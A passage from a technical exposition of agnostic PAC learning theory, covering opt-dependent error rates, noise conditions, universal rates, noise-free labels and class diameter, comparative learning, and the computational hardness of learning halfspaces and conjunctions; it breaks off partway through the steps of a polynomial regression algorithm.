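In the region of agreement, the search has either brought the best error far below opt or left only near-optimal rules that are similar to one another, and ERM does well in both cases. The region of disagreement is harder, but its probability is at most about 8·opt. If that probability is 0.01, about 1,000 of 100,000 examples fall in the region, and ERM's excess error there is about √(10/1,000) = 0.1. This adds about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the total error, which is the size of the square-root term.

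The guarantee has the right square-root term but multiplies the d/m term by log⁵(m/d). For d = 10 and m = 100,000, that factor is about 66,000, so the bound exceeds 1. With opt = 0.01, the d/m term, including this factor, is smaller than the square-root term only when m exceeds about 10¹⁹. The algorithm therefore settled a question about rates but did not provide a better method for samples of ordinary size.

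### Voting among several fits

In the realizable setting, improper learners remove the logarithm from ERM's rate by having several hypotheses vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a majority vote of three hypotheses is enough, where each hypothesis perfectly fits a different third of the sample. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three hypotheses are wrong, and hypotheses trained on separate data tend to err in different places.

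Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, extended voting to problems in which no hypothesis is perfect. Their learner splits the sample recursively into many overlapping training sets, runs ERM on a random selection of them, and takes a vote. It does this twice, independently. It then trains one more ERM on examples from the region where the two votes conflict or are close, and uses that rule as the tie-breaker there. The resulting error is at most

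2.1·opt + O(√(opt (d + log(1/δ)) / m) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m).

A factor of 2.1 on opt does little harm when opt is about d/m, because the excess is then about the size of the d/m term. In the example with d/m = 0.0001, an opt of 0.0001 becomes 0.00021. But an opt of 0.01 becomes 0.021 before any other term is added, which is worse than the ERM bound. Asilis and colleagues combined their learner with DisagreeingExperts to get whichever guarantee is better, which left a gap only where opt lies between d/m and log¹⁰(m/d) times d/m. Their learner is also efficient if a fast procedure for ERM exists, since it calls that procedure a modest number of times.

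### A learner that matches the lower bound

Mathiasen and colleagues closed the gap with a learner whose error is within a constant factor of the lower bound on excess error at every opt. The learner starts from leave-one-out prediction, in which a rule is given m inputs and all but one of their labels, and predicts the missing label. The rule does this for each of the m positions, and its score is the fraction of predictions that are wrong.

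We can describe such a rule using a cube whose corners are the 2^m ways of labelling the inputs, with an edge between any two labellings that differ at one input. Hiding one label leaves two possible labellings, which are the two ends of an edge. The rule chooses one end, and we draw an arrow along the edge towards it. If the true labelling is v, the rule makes one mistake for every arrow that points away from v. The task is to direct the arrows so that few leave each corner, and especially few leave corners close to a labelling that H can produce.

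On three inputs, the class H_1 of the two constant functions can produce the labellings 000 and 111. All three arrows at each of these can point inwards, so the rule makes no mistakes if the true labelling is constant. The other six labellings form a ring, and the arrows there can all point the same way round it. The labelling 001 then has one arrow leaving towards 000 and another leaving along the ring, so the rule makes two mistakes on it, while the best constant function makes one.

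For a general class, Mathiasen and colleagues find suitable directions with the help of ERM. Fix a labelling, draw a random half of the inputs, and fit the best hypothesis to that half. Its prediction on an input outside the half does not depend on that input's label, so it is the same for both ends of the corresponding edge and wrong for exactly one of them. Averaging over random halves gives each end a share of the blame, and the two shares add up to 1. The total of the shares at a corner is at most its distance from the nearest labelling in H, plus a term for random fluctuation that depends on d. Hall's theorem, a result about matching, then lets them replace the fractional shares with one arrow per edge without overloading any corner. If the best hypothesis makes k mistakes on the m inputs, the leave-one-out rule makes at most

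k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d

mistakes. The coefficient of k is exactly 1. An earlier construction by Long had 15 there, which rules out a bound of the form opt plus a small excess.

A leave-one-out score is an average, so a good score does not guarantee that failures are rare. Even in the realizable setting, some rules of this kind have a good expected error but do badly too often. The remedy is to average rules trained on increasingly large sets. With k about a third of the sample size, the learner trains one rule on the first k examples, another on the first k + 1, and so on up to the first 2k − 1. Each rule can be tested on the next example, which it has not seen, and the proof uses these tests to show that the average of the rules is reliably good.

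The average is a score between 0 and 1, which the learner must turn into a label. A cut-off of 1/2, which is a majority vote, can double the error. In the realizable setting this changes the error bound by only a constant factor, but here it would turn opt into 2·opt. The learner therefore picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the next k examples.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final error is at most

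opt + 2·10⁸ × (√(opt (d + log(48/δ)) / m) + (d + log(48/δ)) / m).

The constant of 2·10⁸ makes the bound useless for planning. In the example with d = 10, opt = 0.01 and 100,000 examples, the right-hand side is above 200,000, although no error can exceed 1. At δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1/2, the error of random guessing, only from about 3 × 10¹⁶ examples. The constant comes from a chain of inequalities in the proof, and the learner may do far better than the bound. Computing the rule as described still requires directing the edges of a cube with 2^m corners, which is infeasible even for 100 examples. The theorem shows how the bound depends on opt, d and m, but it is not a reason to replace ERM when there are 100,000 examples.

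### Noise that stays away from a coin toss

A problem can be easier even when opt is not small. Suppose the best rule is in the class, but recording errors flip each label with probability 0.2. Then opt is 0.2, and the opt-dependent rate is hardly better than the worst-case one. But the noise is benign, because no input has a label that is close to a coin toss.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, studied this case under what others now call Massart's condition. It has two parts. The Bayes optimal predictor must belong to H, and at every input x the probability p(x) that the label is 1 must satisfy

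|2p(x) − 1| ≥ h

for some fixed margin h. With h = 1 there is no noise, and with h = 0 there is no restriction on it. Flipping one label in five gives p(x) = 0.2 or 0.8, so h = 0.6. ERM then has an expected excess error of order

(d / (mh)) × (1 + log(mh²/d)),

provided that h is larger than √(d/m). They also proved a matching lower bound apart from the logarithm.

The margin helps because a rule that disagrees with the best one on a fraction q of inputs loses at least h on average at each of them, so its excess error is at least hq. The difference between the two training errors depends only on those inputs and fluctuates by about √(q/m). The rule can have a lower training error than the best one only if hq is at most about √(q/m), so q is at most about 1/(h²m) and the excess error is at most about 1/(hm). This bound grows by a factor of d for a class of VC dimension d. For d = 10, m = 100,000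 and h = 0.6, the rate is about 0.0015 with the logarithm, compared with 0.0045 from the opt-dependent rate without ERM's logarithms. The two coins used to show that about 1/ε² examples are needed have a margin of only 0.05, and the margin needed for that argument shrinks as ε does.

Whether the logarithm is necessary depends on the class. *Localization of VC Classes* (Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke, 2016) describes a bound in which the star number limits the logarithm. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs on which some hypothesis has, for each input, another hypothesis in H that differs from it at that input and at no other in the set. For H_2, whose functions switch label at most once, the star number is 2, so the logarithm stays bounded. Functions in H_3 can differ from a constant at any single point of any set, so the star number is infinite although the VC dimension is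 only 3. Even d and the star number together do not determine the rate of ERM, and Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke replaced them with a measure based on how many labellings lie close to the best one.

Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a weaker condition, often named after Tsybakov, that allows some inputs to have nearly random labels if there are not too many of them. Under it, a rule that disagrees with the best one on a fraction q of inputs must have excess error at least (hq)^κ, for some κ of at least 1. The same balancing argument gives a rate of order (d/m)^(κ/(2κ−1)), up to a logarithmic factor. For κ = 1 this is d/m, as under Massart's condition, and as κ grows it approaches √(d/m). With κ = 2 and d/m = 0.0001, the rate is about 0.002.

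These results rely heavily on H containing the best rule of any kind. *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) notes that knowing such a class is a strong assumption. When H does not contain that rule, a margin no longer guarantees a gap in error. In the segments problem with a noise-free target of 100 segments and H_50, the margin is the largest possible, h = 1, yet two hypotheses with the lowest error can disagree on half of the interval. Disagreeing with the best hypothesis therefore need not increase the error. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, identify hypotheses that are far apart but have near-minimal error as the main reason that ERM converges slowly. They designed an improper learner that recovers a rate of order 1/(hm), up to logarithms, when no two hypotheses in H differ on more than a fixed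 number of inputs. H_50 on a continuum does not meet that condition.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy also found a way to avoid the slow rate without assuming anything about the noise or that the class contains the best rule. They let the learner abstain on an input for a loss of 1/2 − p, slightly less than the expected loss of guessing. For any fixed p above 0, their learner's overall loss, counting abstentions, exceeds opt by at most order (d/m) log(m/d). The slow rate comes from inputs on which the learner cannot tell which of two good rules is right, and abstaining on those inputs incurs less loss than guessing. This abstention loss is realistic if someone else can label them slightly better than a coin toss.

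### Rates for one fixed distribution

The results so far bound the error for the worst distribution at each sample size. The two-coin argument, for example, uses coins with closer biases for larger samples. In an application, the distribution stays the same as the sample grows. With the coins that gave a failure rate of 24 per cent after 199 tosses, a majority vote after 10,000 tosses fails about three times in ten million.

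The theory of universal rates covers this situation. A class has a universal rate R(m) if some learner's excess error is at most C·R(cm) for every distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. Hanneke and Moran proved in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that every class with at least two hypotheses has one of four optimal rates in the agnostic setting.

Every finite class, such as H_1 with its two constant functions, has an **exponential rate, e^(−m)**. In a finite class, the lowest error and the next lowest differ by a gap g. ERM returns a worse hypothesis only if some training error differs from the true error by at least g/2, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by 2|H|e^(−g²m/2). The worst-case rate for the same class is 1/√m, because an adversary can shrink g as m grows.

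When the rate is **nearly exponential, e^(−o(m))**, a learner can achieve any rate e^(−ψ(m)) in which ψ grows more slowly than m, but cannot achieve e^(−m). An example is the class of thresholds on the natural numbers, which assign 0 to every number below some integer and 1 to the rest.

At the **o(m^(−1/2))** rate, the excess error shrinks faster than 1/√m for every distribution, but no specific faster rate holds for all of them. Thresholds on the real line have this rate, and so does H_d on [0,1] for every d ≥ 2.

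For some classes, convergence can be **arbitrarily slow**. Some learner still approaches the best error in H for every distribution, but for any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which it converges more slowly. This is true of any class that can label an infinite set of inputs in every possible way, and of the union of all the H_d.

A game between a learner and an opponent distinguishes the infinite classes. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The game continues as long as some hypothesis in H agrees with all the declared labels. With thresholds on the real line, the opponent can always name a point between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so the game can go on for ever. With thresholds on the natural numbers, a label of 1 at the integer 1,000 leaves only finitely many thresholds,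 so the game must end. If the opponent can keep the game going whatever the learner guesses, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree and cannot have a nearly exponential rate. In a version that is harder for the opponent, they name one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, and every labelling of each group must still be possible. The classes with arbitrarily slow rates are those for which the opponent can continue this version for ever.

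Universal rates do not divide classes the way the VC dimension does. One example is the class of functions on pairs of natural numbers that never switch from 1 to 0 when either number increases. This class has infinite VC dimension, so no worst-case guarantee exists, yet its universal rate is nearly exponential.

ERM does not reach all of these rates. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that it has only three: e^(−m) for finite classes, o(m^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow or worse for the rest.

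| Class | Worst case over distributions | ERM, fixed distribution | Best learner, fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_1 (two constant functions) | 1/√m | e^(−m) | e^(−m) |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | 1/√m | o(m^(−1/2)) | e^(−o(m)) |
| H_50 on [0,1] | 1/√m | o(m^(−1/2)) | o(m^(−1/2)) |
| Non-decreasing functions on pairs of natural numbers | no guarantee | arbitrarily slow or worse | e^(−o(m)) |
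| Union of all H_d | no guarantee | arbitrarily slow or worse | arbitrarily slow |

Misspecification is the easy case in this theory. Hanneke and Moran's learner includes a procedure whose error approaches that of the Bayes optimal predictor on every distribution. If the best hypothesis in H is worse than that predictor, the procedure eventually does better than everything in H, and the excess error becomes negative. With H_50 and a clean target of 100 segments, the procedure's error tends to 0 while opt stays at 0.25. The rates in the table therefore reflect distributions on which H contains a rule as accurate as the Bayes optimal predictor, or rules whose error comes arbitrarily close to that predictor's.

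These rates describe the eventual shape of a learning curve, but they cannot be used to work out how many examples a project needs, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. With a gap g of 0.0001, for example, an exponential rate is not noticeable until m reaches hundreds of millions.

### Hypotheses that are silent on some inputs

To reach the o(m^(−1/2)) rate, Hanneke and Moran use the data to construct a partial concept class, a notion that Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran introduced in 2021. A partial concept may be undefined at some inputs, and an undefined prediction counts as a mistake. This lets a class encode assumptions about the data, for example that few inputs lie near the boundary between the two labels.

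Suppose the functions in the segments problem can have any number of segments, but each is undefined within 0.01 of every switch. Two inputs with different labels must then be more than 0.02 apart, so no set of more than 50 inputs can receive every possible labelling. This partial version of the union of all the H_d has VC dimension 50, whereas the union itself has infinite VC dimension. However, opt now includes the probability that an input falls within 0.01 of a switch.

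Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, recalls that finite VC dimension still characterises learnability here, but that ERM may fail. One possible remedy is to fill in the undefined values and learn the resulting ordinary class. This works in the segments example, because each partial function agrees, wherever it is defined, with some member of H_50, but it does not work for every partial class. Alon and his co-authors, for whom this was a central question according to *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023), found a partial class that is easy to learn although no ordinary class of bounded VC dimension can represent it. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) traces this result to work in communication complexity and graph theory.

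For partial classes, the upper and lower bounds on the optimal agnostic sample size differed by a factor of log²(d/ε), which is about 48 at d = 10 and ε = 0.01. Zou closed this gap with a learner that needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same as for ordinary classes. The learner replaces the leave-one-out rule of Mathiasen and colleagues but keeps their averaging over growing training sets and their final choice of a cut-off. The proof cannot follow the usual argument for ERM because uniform convergence is not available for partial classes.

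## Noise-free labels from a function outside the class

An agnostic learner for a class H of VC dimension d can need on the order of d/ε² examples when the labels behave like coin tosses. In some problems, every input has one fixed label, but the function producing the labels lies outside H. Ben-David and Urner thought this a reasonable model for data with very many features, since together the features may almost determine the label. Whether a learner needs fewer examples in this setting depends on how many inputs two members of H can disagree on.

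### Remembering labels that never change

When labels are noise-free, a single example of an input is enough to know its label. Storing the sample was a poor way to learn about papayas because no papaya appeared twice. Storing examples helps when inputs recur, and using a stored label never adds a mistake.

Ashkezari's master's thesis, *Refining the Sample Complexity of Comparative Learning* (2025), gives an example with two inputs. The first always has label 0 and the second always has label 1, while H contains only the two constant functions. Suppose one input has probability 0.525 and the other 0.475, but the learner does not know which is more common. The better constant function errs on the less common input, so opt is 0.475, and the other function has an excess error of 0.05. A proper learner must find out which input is more common. This is the problem of telling two coins apart, and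 it takes about 1,080 examples to reduce the failure rate to 5 per cent. A learner that memorises only has to see both inputs, which happens about 97 per cent of the time with six examples, and its error is then 0.

Knowing both labels in advance would not help the proper learner, because it still would not know the probabilities. Ben-David and Urner found the same gap in larger classes. Some classes of VC dimension d can be learned from about d/ε noise-free examples, but every proper learner for them, including ERM, needs on the order of d/ε².

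### The diameter of a class

In the coin argument for the 1/ε² lower bound, the learner draws the same input many times and sees a fresh toss each time. With fixed labels, a repeated input gives no new information. We can adapt the argument by spreading the probability evenly over far more inputs than there are examples, tossing the biased coin once for each input, and keeping the results as permanent labels. The learner then rarely sees an input twice, so nearly every example is a new toss, and the labels it has seen cover a negligible part of the distribution. If two members of H disagree on all of these inputs, choosing between them is as hard as before. Ben-David and Urner's version of the argument uses at least 1/ε³ inputs.

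This suggests measuring a class by its diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree, or infinity if there is no largest number. K is at least the VC dimension d, because a class that shatters d inputs contains two functions that disagree on all of them. The class of functions on the natural numbers that are 1 on at most five inputs has VC dimension 5 and diameter 10, because two of its members can differ on up to ten inputs. The two constant functions in H_1 disagree on every point of [0,1], so H_1 has infinite diameter although its VC dimension is 1.

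Ben-David and Urner proved that every class of infinite diameter still requires on the order of 1/ε² examples, and that for each d some class requires d/ε². If the diameter K is finite, about K/ε examples are enough. Ashkezari's short proof uses a learner that picks any h0 in H before seeing data, memorises the sample, and predicts with h0 on all other inputs. At most K/ε inputs have probability at least ε/K, and a sample of (K/ε) ln(K/(εδ)) examples contains all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. Every input outside such a sample has probability below ε/K, and h0 differs from the best hypothesis on at most K of them, so the learner's error exceeds the best hypothesis's by less than ε.

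This learner never uses the data to compare hypotheses, so it can need many more examples than ERM when K is large. For K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.45 million examples. If H contains only two functions, ERM needs at most about 88,000 for the same guarantee, even with noisy labels.

### Adding memory to ERM

Ben-David and colleagues later combined the two methods. Their learner runs ERM and then replaces its answer with the stored label on every input in the sample. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needs is

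(K^(1/3) d^(2/3) + K^(1/3) min(log(1/δ), K)^(2/3) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

For fixed d and δ this is about K^(1/3)/ε. Except for trivial classes, every class needs at least on the order of

(K^(1/3) min(log(1/δ), K)^(2/3) + d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples when ε is small enough. The two expressions differ only in the term that depends on d. For every d, and every K that is at least d and above a fixed constant, Ben-David and colleagues also constructed a class for which the larger expression is the right one up to logarithms.

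With ε = 0.01 and d = 1, and ignoring constants, logarithms and δ, the three rates compare as follows.

| Diameter K | Memory alone, K/ε | Memory and ERM, K^(1/3)/ε | Arbitrary labels, 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 215 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 4,642 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Noise-free labels no longer give an advantage once K reaches 1/ε³, which is also the number of inputs in Ben-David and Urner's argument for infinite diameter.

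The cube root comes from balancing the errors ERM makes against those that memorizing labels corrects. Suppose H contains only h0 and h1, which disagree on 1,000 inputs. They make the same mistakes on all other inputs, so only these 1,000 matter for comparing them. Let q be the total probability of these inputs, spread evenly among them, and let h1 be the better hypothesis.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 examples, q = 0.1, and h1 is right on 55 per cent of the region while h0 is right on the other 45. About 100 examples fall in the region. The share on which h1 is right has a standard deviation of 0.05, so ERM picks h0 roughly one time in six. Choosing h0 raises the error by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. But the sample contains about 95 different inputs from the region, and h0 is wrong on nearly half of them. Memorising their labels corrects those mistakes and reduces the error by about 0.005, which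 leaves an excess error of about 0.005.

Now let q = 0.4. About 400 examples fall in the region, and ERM is likely to choose wrongly only if h1 has a smaller lead, say 52.5 per cent against 47.5. A wrong choice then adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the error. Memory now covers about 330 of the 1,000 inputs and reduces the error by about 0.065, so the learner has a lower error than h1 even though ERM picked the wrong function. If q is far below 0.1, a wrong choice adds little error because the region is small.

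In general, about mq of the m examples fall in the region. ERM chooses the wrong hypothesis only if h1's lead is at most about 1/√(mq), and memorised labels correct a fraction of the region of order mq/K. These two quantities are equal when mq is about K^(2/3), and the excess error from a wrong choice is then q/√(mq), or K^(1/3)/m. Setting this to ε gives m = K^(1/3)/ε. An uneven distribution helps the learner, because more probable inputs enter the sample sooner.

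For two hypotheses the constants are small enough to use. Ben-David and colleagues prove that

8 (K^(1/3) ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2 ln(4/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, which for K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 is about 28,400.

The guarantee for two hypotheses extends to larger finite classes because the hypothesis that ERM picks from the whole class also has the lower training error in any pair containing it. If the guarantee holds for all pairs at once, it therefore covers the learner's output compared with every other hypothesis, and the union bound over pairs only replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(|H|/δ). For an infinite class, the learner uses part of the sample to reduce H to one representative for each labelling that H can produce on those inputs, much as in the construction of Hopkins and colleagues. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most d times a logarithmic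 factor, which is the source of d^(2/3) in the bound.

### Rare inputs that the sample misses

A region of small total probability spread over many inputs is hard for every learner. The lower bound of Ben-David and colleagues puts probability 1 − q on a single anchor input, where h0 and h1 agree, and spreads q evenly over K inputs where they disagree. A fair coin picks h0 or h1 as the favourite. For each rare input, a single toss of a biased coin then fixes the label permanently, and the label matches the favourite with probability 1/2 + γ.

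A sample of m examples contains at most about mq rare inputs. Identifying the favourite takes on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² tosses, so the learner cannot identify it while mq is smaller than that. Memorising the labels in the sample does not make up for this while the sample covers less than a fraction γ of the rare inputs, that is, while mq is below γK. With γ of order (log(1/δ)/K)^(1/3) and q of order ε/γ, both conditions hold until m reaches the order of K^(1/3) log(1/δ)^(2/3)/ε.

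Suppose a learner achieved a small excess error with fewer examples. Its predictions would have to match the favourite label on more than half of the rare inputs missing from its sample, so a majority vote over those predictions would identify the favourite. But the sample does not contain enough information to identify it. The learner therefore fails too often on average over the random labellings, and hence on at least one fixed labelling. To make the bound depend on d, the construction divides the rare inputs into d equal blocks, each with its own favourite label, and uses the class of functions that are constant on each block and 0 on the anchor. This class has VC dimension d and diameter K.

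The cube root does not carry over to online learning, where an opponent chooses the inputs one by one and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. A learner that memorises past labels and uses a fixed h0 on new inputs makes at most K more mistakes than the best hypothesis, because each extra mistake occurs the first time an input appears on which h0 and the best hypothesis disagree. Ben-David and colleagues show that, for some classes, no learner can improve on order K over a long enough sequence.

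### Classes of infinite diameter

Many familiar classes, including every H_d on [0,1], have infinite diameter. Learning them requires at least on the order of 1/ε² examples, but the factor multiplying 1/ε² can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues bound this factor from below and above using two variants of the VC dimension.

The lower bound uses the **set VC dimension**, the largest number of groups of inputs, each as large as one likes, to which H can assign every combination of 0 and 1 labels, with one label per group. The upper bound uses the **perturbation VC dimension**, the lowest VC dimension achievable by altering each hypothesis on at most k inputs, for a fixed k. If this dimension is p, then p/ε² + k/ε examples are enough, up to logarithms. The learner runs ERM over the simplified class and uses memorized labels for the altered inputs.

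One example is the class of functions on the natural numbers that are constant except on at most ten inputs. In any labelling of 21 inputs, the less common label appears at most ten times, so the class shatters them. It cannot split 22 inputs evenly, so its VC dimension is 21. Undoing the exceptions leaves the two constant functions, so the perturbation VC dimension is 1. The set VC dimension is also 1, since giving different labels to two groups of more than ten inputs would take more than ten exceptions. Noise-free learning therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² + 10/ε examples, compared with 21/ε² for noisy labels.

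Noise-free labels give no comparable gain for H_50. If the interval is cut into 50 equal pieces, a function with 50 segments can label the pieces in any pattern. The set VC dimension is therefore 50, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. The perturbation VC dimension lies between them, so it is also 50. Up to logarithmic factors, a learner that uses H_50 on a noise-free target with 100 segments has the same worst-case guarantee as it would with noisy labels.

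Storing the inputs as 32-bit numbers makes the diameter finite, about 4.3 billion. But the bound for finite diameter is below 50/ε² only when ε is under about 0.002, which means a sample size of roughly 10 million or more.

Ben-David and colleagues leave open whether the two variants can differ. If they always coincide, the number of noise-free examples needed for small ε is known up to logarithmic factors.

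### When the target belongs to a known class

So far the target could be any function. *Comparative Learning* (Hu and Peale, 2022) instead assumes that the target belongs to a known source class S and compares the learner with a benchmark class B. For every target in S, the learner's error must be at most ε more than that of the best function in B. This is ordinary realizable learning when S and B are the same class, and agnostic learning with noise-free labels when S contains every function.

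Hu and Peale define the mutual VC dimension of S and B as the size of the largest set of inputs that both classes shatter. Comparative learning is possible from a finite sample exactly when this dimension, v, is finite. The required sample size is then at least of order v/ε and, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order v/ε².

Learning can be easy even when both classes have infinite VC dimension. Let S contain every function on [0,1] that is 1 on the left half and arbitrary on the right, and let B contain every function that is arbitrary on the left half and 1 on the right. No point is shattered by both classes. If the target is in S, a learner that answers 1 everywhere does at least as well as every function in B without seeing any data, because it is always correct on the left half and agrees with every function in B on the right. However, ERM over B can do badly. If the target is 1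 everywhere, B contains a function that is 1 on the sampled points and the right half and 0 everywhere else, and this function fits the sample perfectly.

The proof of the upper bound uses partial concepts. For each s in S and b in B, Hu and Peale define an agreement function that gives the common label where s and b agree and is undefined where they differ. When s is the target, the agreement function counts as wrong exactly where b is wrong. An agnostic learner for the class of all agreement functions therefore competes with the best function in B. The VC dimension of this class is the mutual VC dimension. Zou's learner for partial classes improves the upper bound to (v + log(1/δ))/ε², without the extra logarithms.

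The mutual VC dimension does not determine whether the sample complexity scales as v/ε or v/ε². In the conference paper *Refining the Sample Complexity of Comparative Learning*, Ashkezari and Urner (2025) look for conditions that do, and Ashkezari's thesis gives them in full. If r, the smallest of the VC dimension of S, the diameter of B and the diameter of the agreement class, is finite, then about r/ε examples are enough. On the order of 1/ε² examples are needed if S shatters arbitrarily large sets on which two functions in B disagree everywhere. No known conditions cover every pair of classes.

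Prior knowledge of the target can reduce the number of examples needed, as the segments problem shows. Let B be H_50, and suppose the learner knows that the target has at most 100 segments, so S is H_100. The mutual VC dimension is 50, but the VC dimension of S is 100, so about 100/ε examples are enough. At ε = 0.01 that is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 500,000 if the target could be any function. The learner looks for a function in S that fits the sample perfectly. If the target has 100 equal segments, this function has an error of about 0.01, while the best function in H_50 has an error of 0.25.

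The saving disappears for small ε if the learner has to return a member of H_50. Ashkezari and Urner connect this setting, called proper learning, with model distillation, in which a small or interpretable model learns from the labels of a larger one. If 51 inputs lie in a row with alternating labels, no function with 50 segments can match every label, but for each input some such function errs only on that input. When one input is slightly less likely than the rest, a proper learner has to find it, which takes at least on the order of 1/(51ε²) examples by a bound in Ashkezari's thesis. When ε is below about 1/5,100, this exceeds the 100/ε examples that an improper learner needs.

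The standard axioms of set theory cannot always settle whether a proper learner exists. Let S contain only the function that is 1 on every real number, and let B contain the functions that are 1 on some finite set of reals and 0 elsewhere. An improper learner can answer 1 everywhere and needs no data. A proper learner has to name a finite set whose probability is nearly as large as that of any finite set. Ashkezari shows that, for distributions concentrated on countably many points, the axioms neither prove nor refute that such a learner exists.

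## The computational difficulty of finding the best hypothesis

ERM comes close to opt from a reasonable number of examples, but only if a computer can find the hypothesis with the lowest training error. For functions on an interval this is easy. Kearns and colleagues, in the paper that named agnostic learning, solved it with dynamic programming, which builds a table of answers to smaller problems. Their method sorts the examples from left to right and, for each i and j, records the best function with j segments on the first i examples. To fill in an entry, it tries every starting point for the last segment and combines the best label for that segment with the table's entry for the examples before it. With 2,000 examples and 50 segments this takes about 100 million steps, or a few seconds on a computer. The method finds the member of H_50 with the lowest training error whatever the target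 looks like.

The method relies on the order of points on a line. Inputs with many features have no such order, and even very simple hypothesis classes on these inputs can be hard to search.

### Halfspaces with and without a perfect fit

A halfspace classifies an input by comparing a weighted sum of its features with a threshold. With labels −1 and +1, it predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b sets the threshold. For papayas described by colour and softness, it draws a straight line between those it predicts are good and those it predicts are bad. With n features, the class of halfspaces has VC dimension n + 1, so the sample sizes needed are modest.

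Each example gives a linear inequality, y(w·x + b) ≥ 1. If some halfspace fits every example, linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. Otherwise the inequalities contradict one another, and the learner has to choose which to violate. With two features it can use brute force. Any line can slide and turn until it touches two examples, so for 2,000 examples it is enough to try the two million lines through pairs of them. With 100 features, the candidates are the more than 10^170 hyperplanes through sets of 100 examples.

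Kalai, Klivans and colleagues point out in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* that efficient algorithms exist when a halfspace generates the labels and each label is then flipped independently with the same probability. The hard case is when the best halfspace's mistakes form a pattern, as they do when the target function has a different shape.

### Evidence that the problem is hard

Kearns and colleagues proved that agnostic learning is hard for conjunctions, a small subclass of halfspaces. A conjunction answers 1 exactly when every yes/no feature on a chosen list has its required value. The proof turns minimum set cover, which is hard in the worst case, into a learning problem.

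Suppose we want to cover 100 objects with as few as possible of 20 given sets. Each set gets a feature. Each object becomes an example with label 0, whose features are 0 for the sets that contain it and 1 for the rest. Each set becomes an example with label 1, whose only 0 is at its own feature. One more example has label 1, probability 1/2 and 1 everywhere, so the best conjunction never requires a feature to be 0. Adding a set's feature to the conjunction correctly rejects every object in that set but wrongly rejects the set's own example. With the probabilities that Kearns and colleagues chose, each wrong rejection adds 1/8,080 to the error, while failing to reject an object adds more than 1/202. Using all 20 sets therefore adds less error than leaving one object uncovered, so the best conjunction covers every object with the fewest sets.

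An efficient learner that returns conjunctions would therefore imply RP = NP, which means that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists believe this. The labelling function in the construction is a short formula, and the theorem holds even if the learner knows it, so the difficulty lies in searching for the best simple approximation.

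This argument covers only proper learners, because an improper learner that knew the formula could just return it. Kearns and colleagues' argument for improper learners uses DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". For any short DNF formula and any distribution, some conjunction does slightly better than guessing. An efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would do slightly better than guessing on all of these formulas. Boosting, which combines many slightly accurate rules into a very accurate one, would then turn it into an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas. Whether such a learner exists was already a longstanding open question when Kalai and colleagues wrote.

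*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) proves a much stronger result under a stronger assumption. Even if the best halfspace has error at most 0.001, or any other positive constant, no efficient learner of any kind can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any c, so it cannot do noticeably better than guessing. The result assumes that random K-XOR formulas are hard to recognise. Such a formula is a list of constraints, each fixing the product of K variables that take the values −1 and 1. Gaussian elimination finds an assignment that satisfies all the constraints if one exists, but if the best assignment violates even a small constant fraction of them, the known efficient algorithms need a very long list to tell the formula from a random one, in which no assignment satisfies much more than half.

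Daniely's method translates a formula into a labelled sample. A nearly satisfiable formula gives labels that some halfspace fits almost perfectly, while a random formula gives random labels. A good learner could tell the two apart, because after training on part of the sample, its error on the rest would be clearly below 1/2 only in the first case. If distinguishing the formulas is hard, as Daniely assumes, then so is learning. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached much the same conclusion from a more widely trusted assumption, the hardness of the lattice problems that underlie many encryption schemes.

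Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, showed that a procedure that returns only the lowest training error on any data set, without the hypothesis that achieves it, is enough for agnostic learning, although their sample size grows as d³ while ERM's grows as d. If halfspaces are hard to learn agnostically, it must therefore also be hard to count the mistakes that the best halfspace makes.

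### Polynomial regression for a known input distribution

All these results allow the worst distribution of inputs. Kalai and colleagues assumed instead that the inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and left the labels arbitrary. Their algorithm fits a polynomial of some degree r:

1. Draw m examples with labels −1 and +1.
2. Expand each input into all products of at most r features, and use linear programming to find the polynomial p that minimises the average of |p(x) − y|.
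3. Pick a threshold t at random between −1 and 1, and let the rule be the sign of p(x) − t.
4. Repeat these steps 4 log(2/δ)/ε times with fresh examples, and return the rule with the lowest training error.

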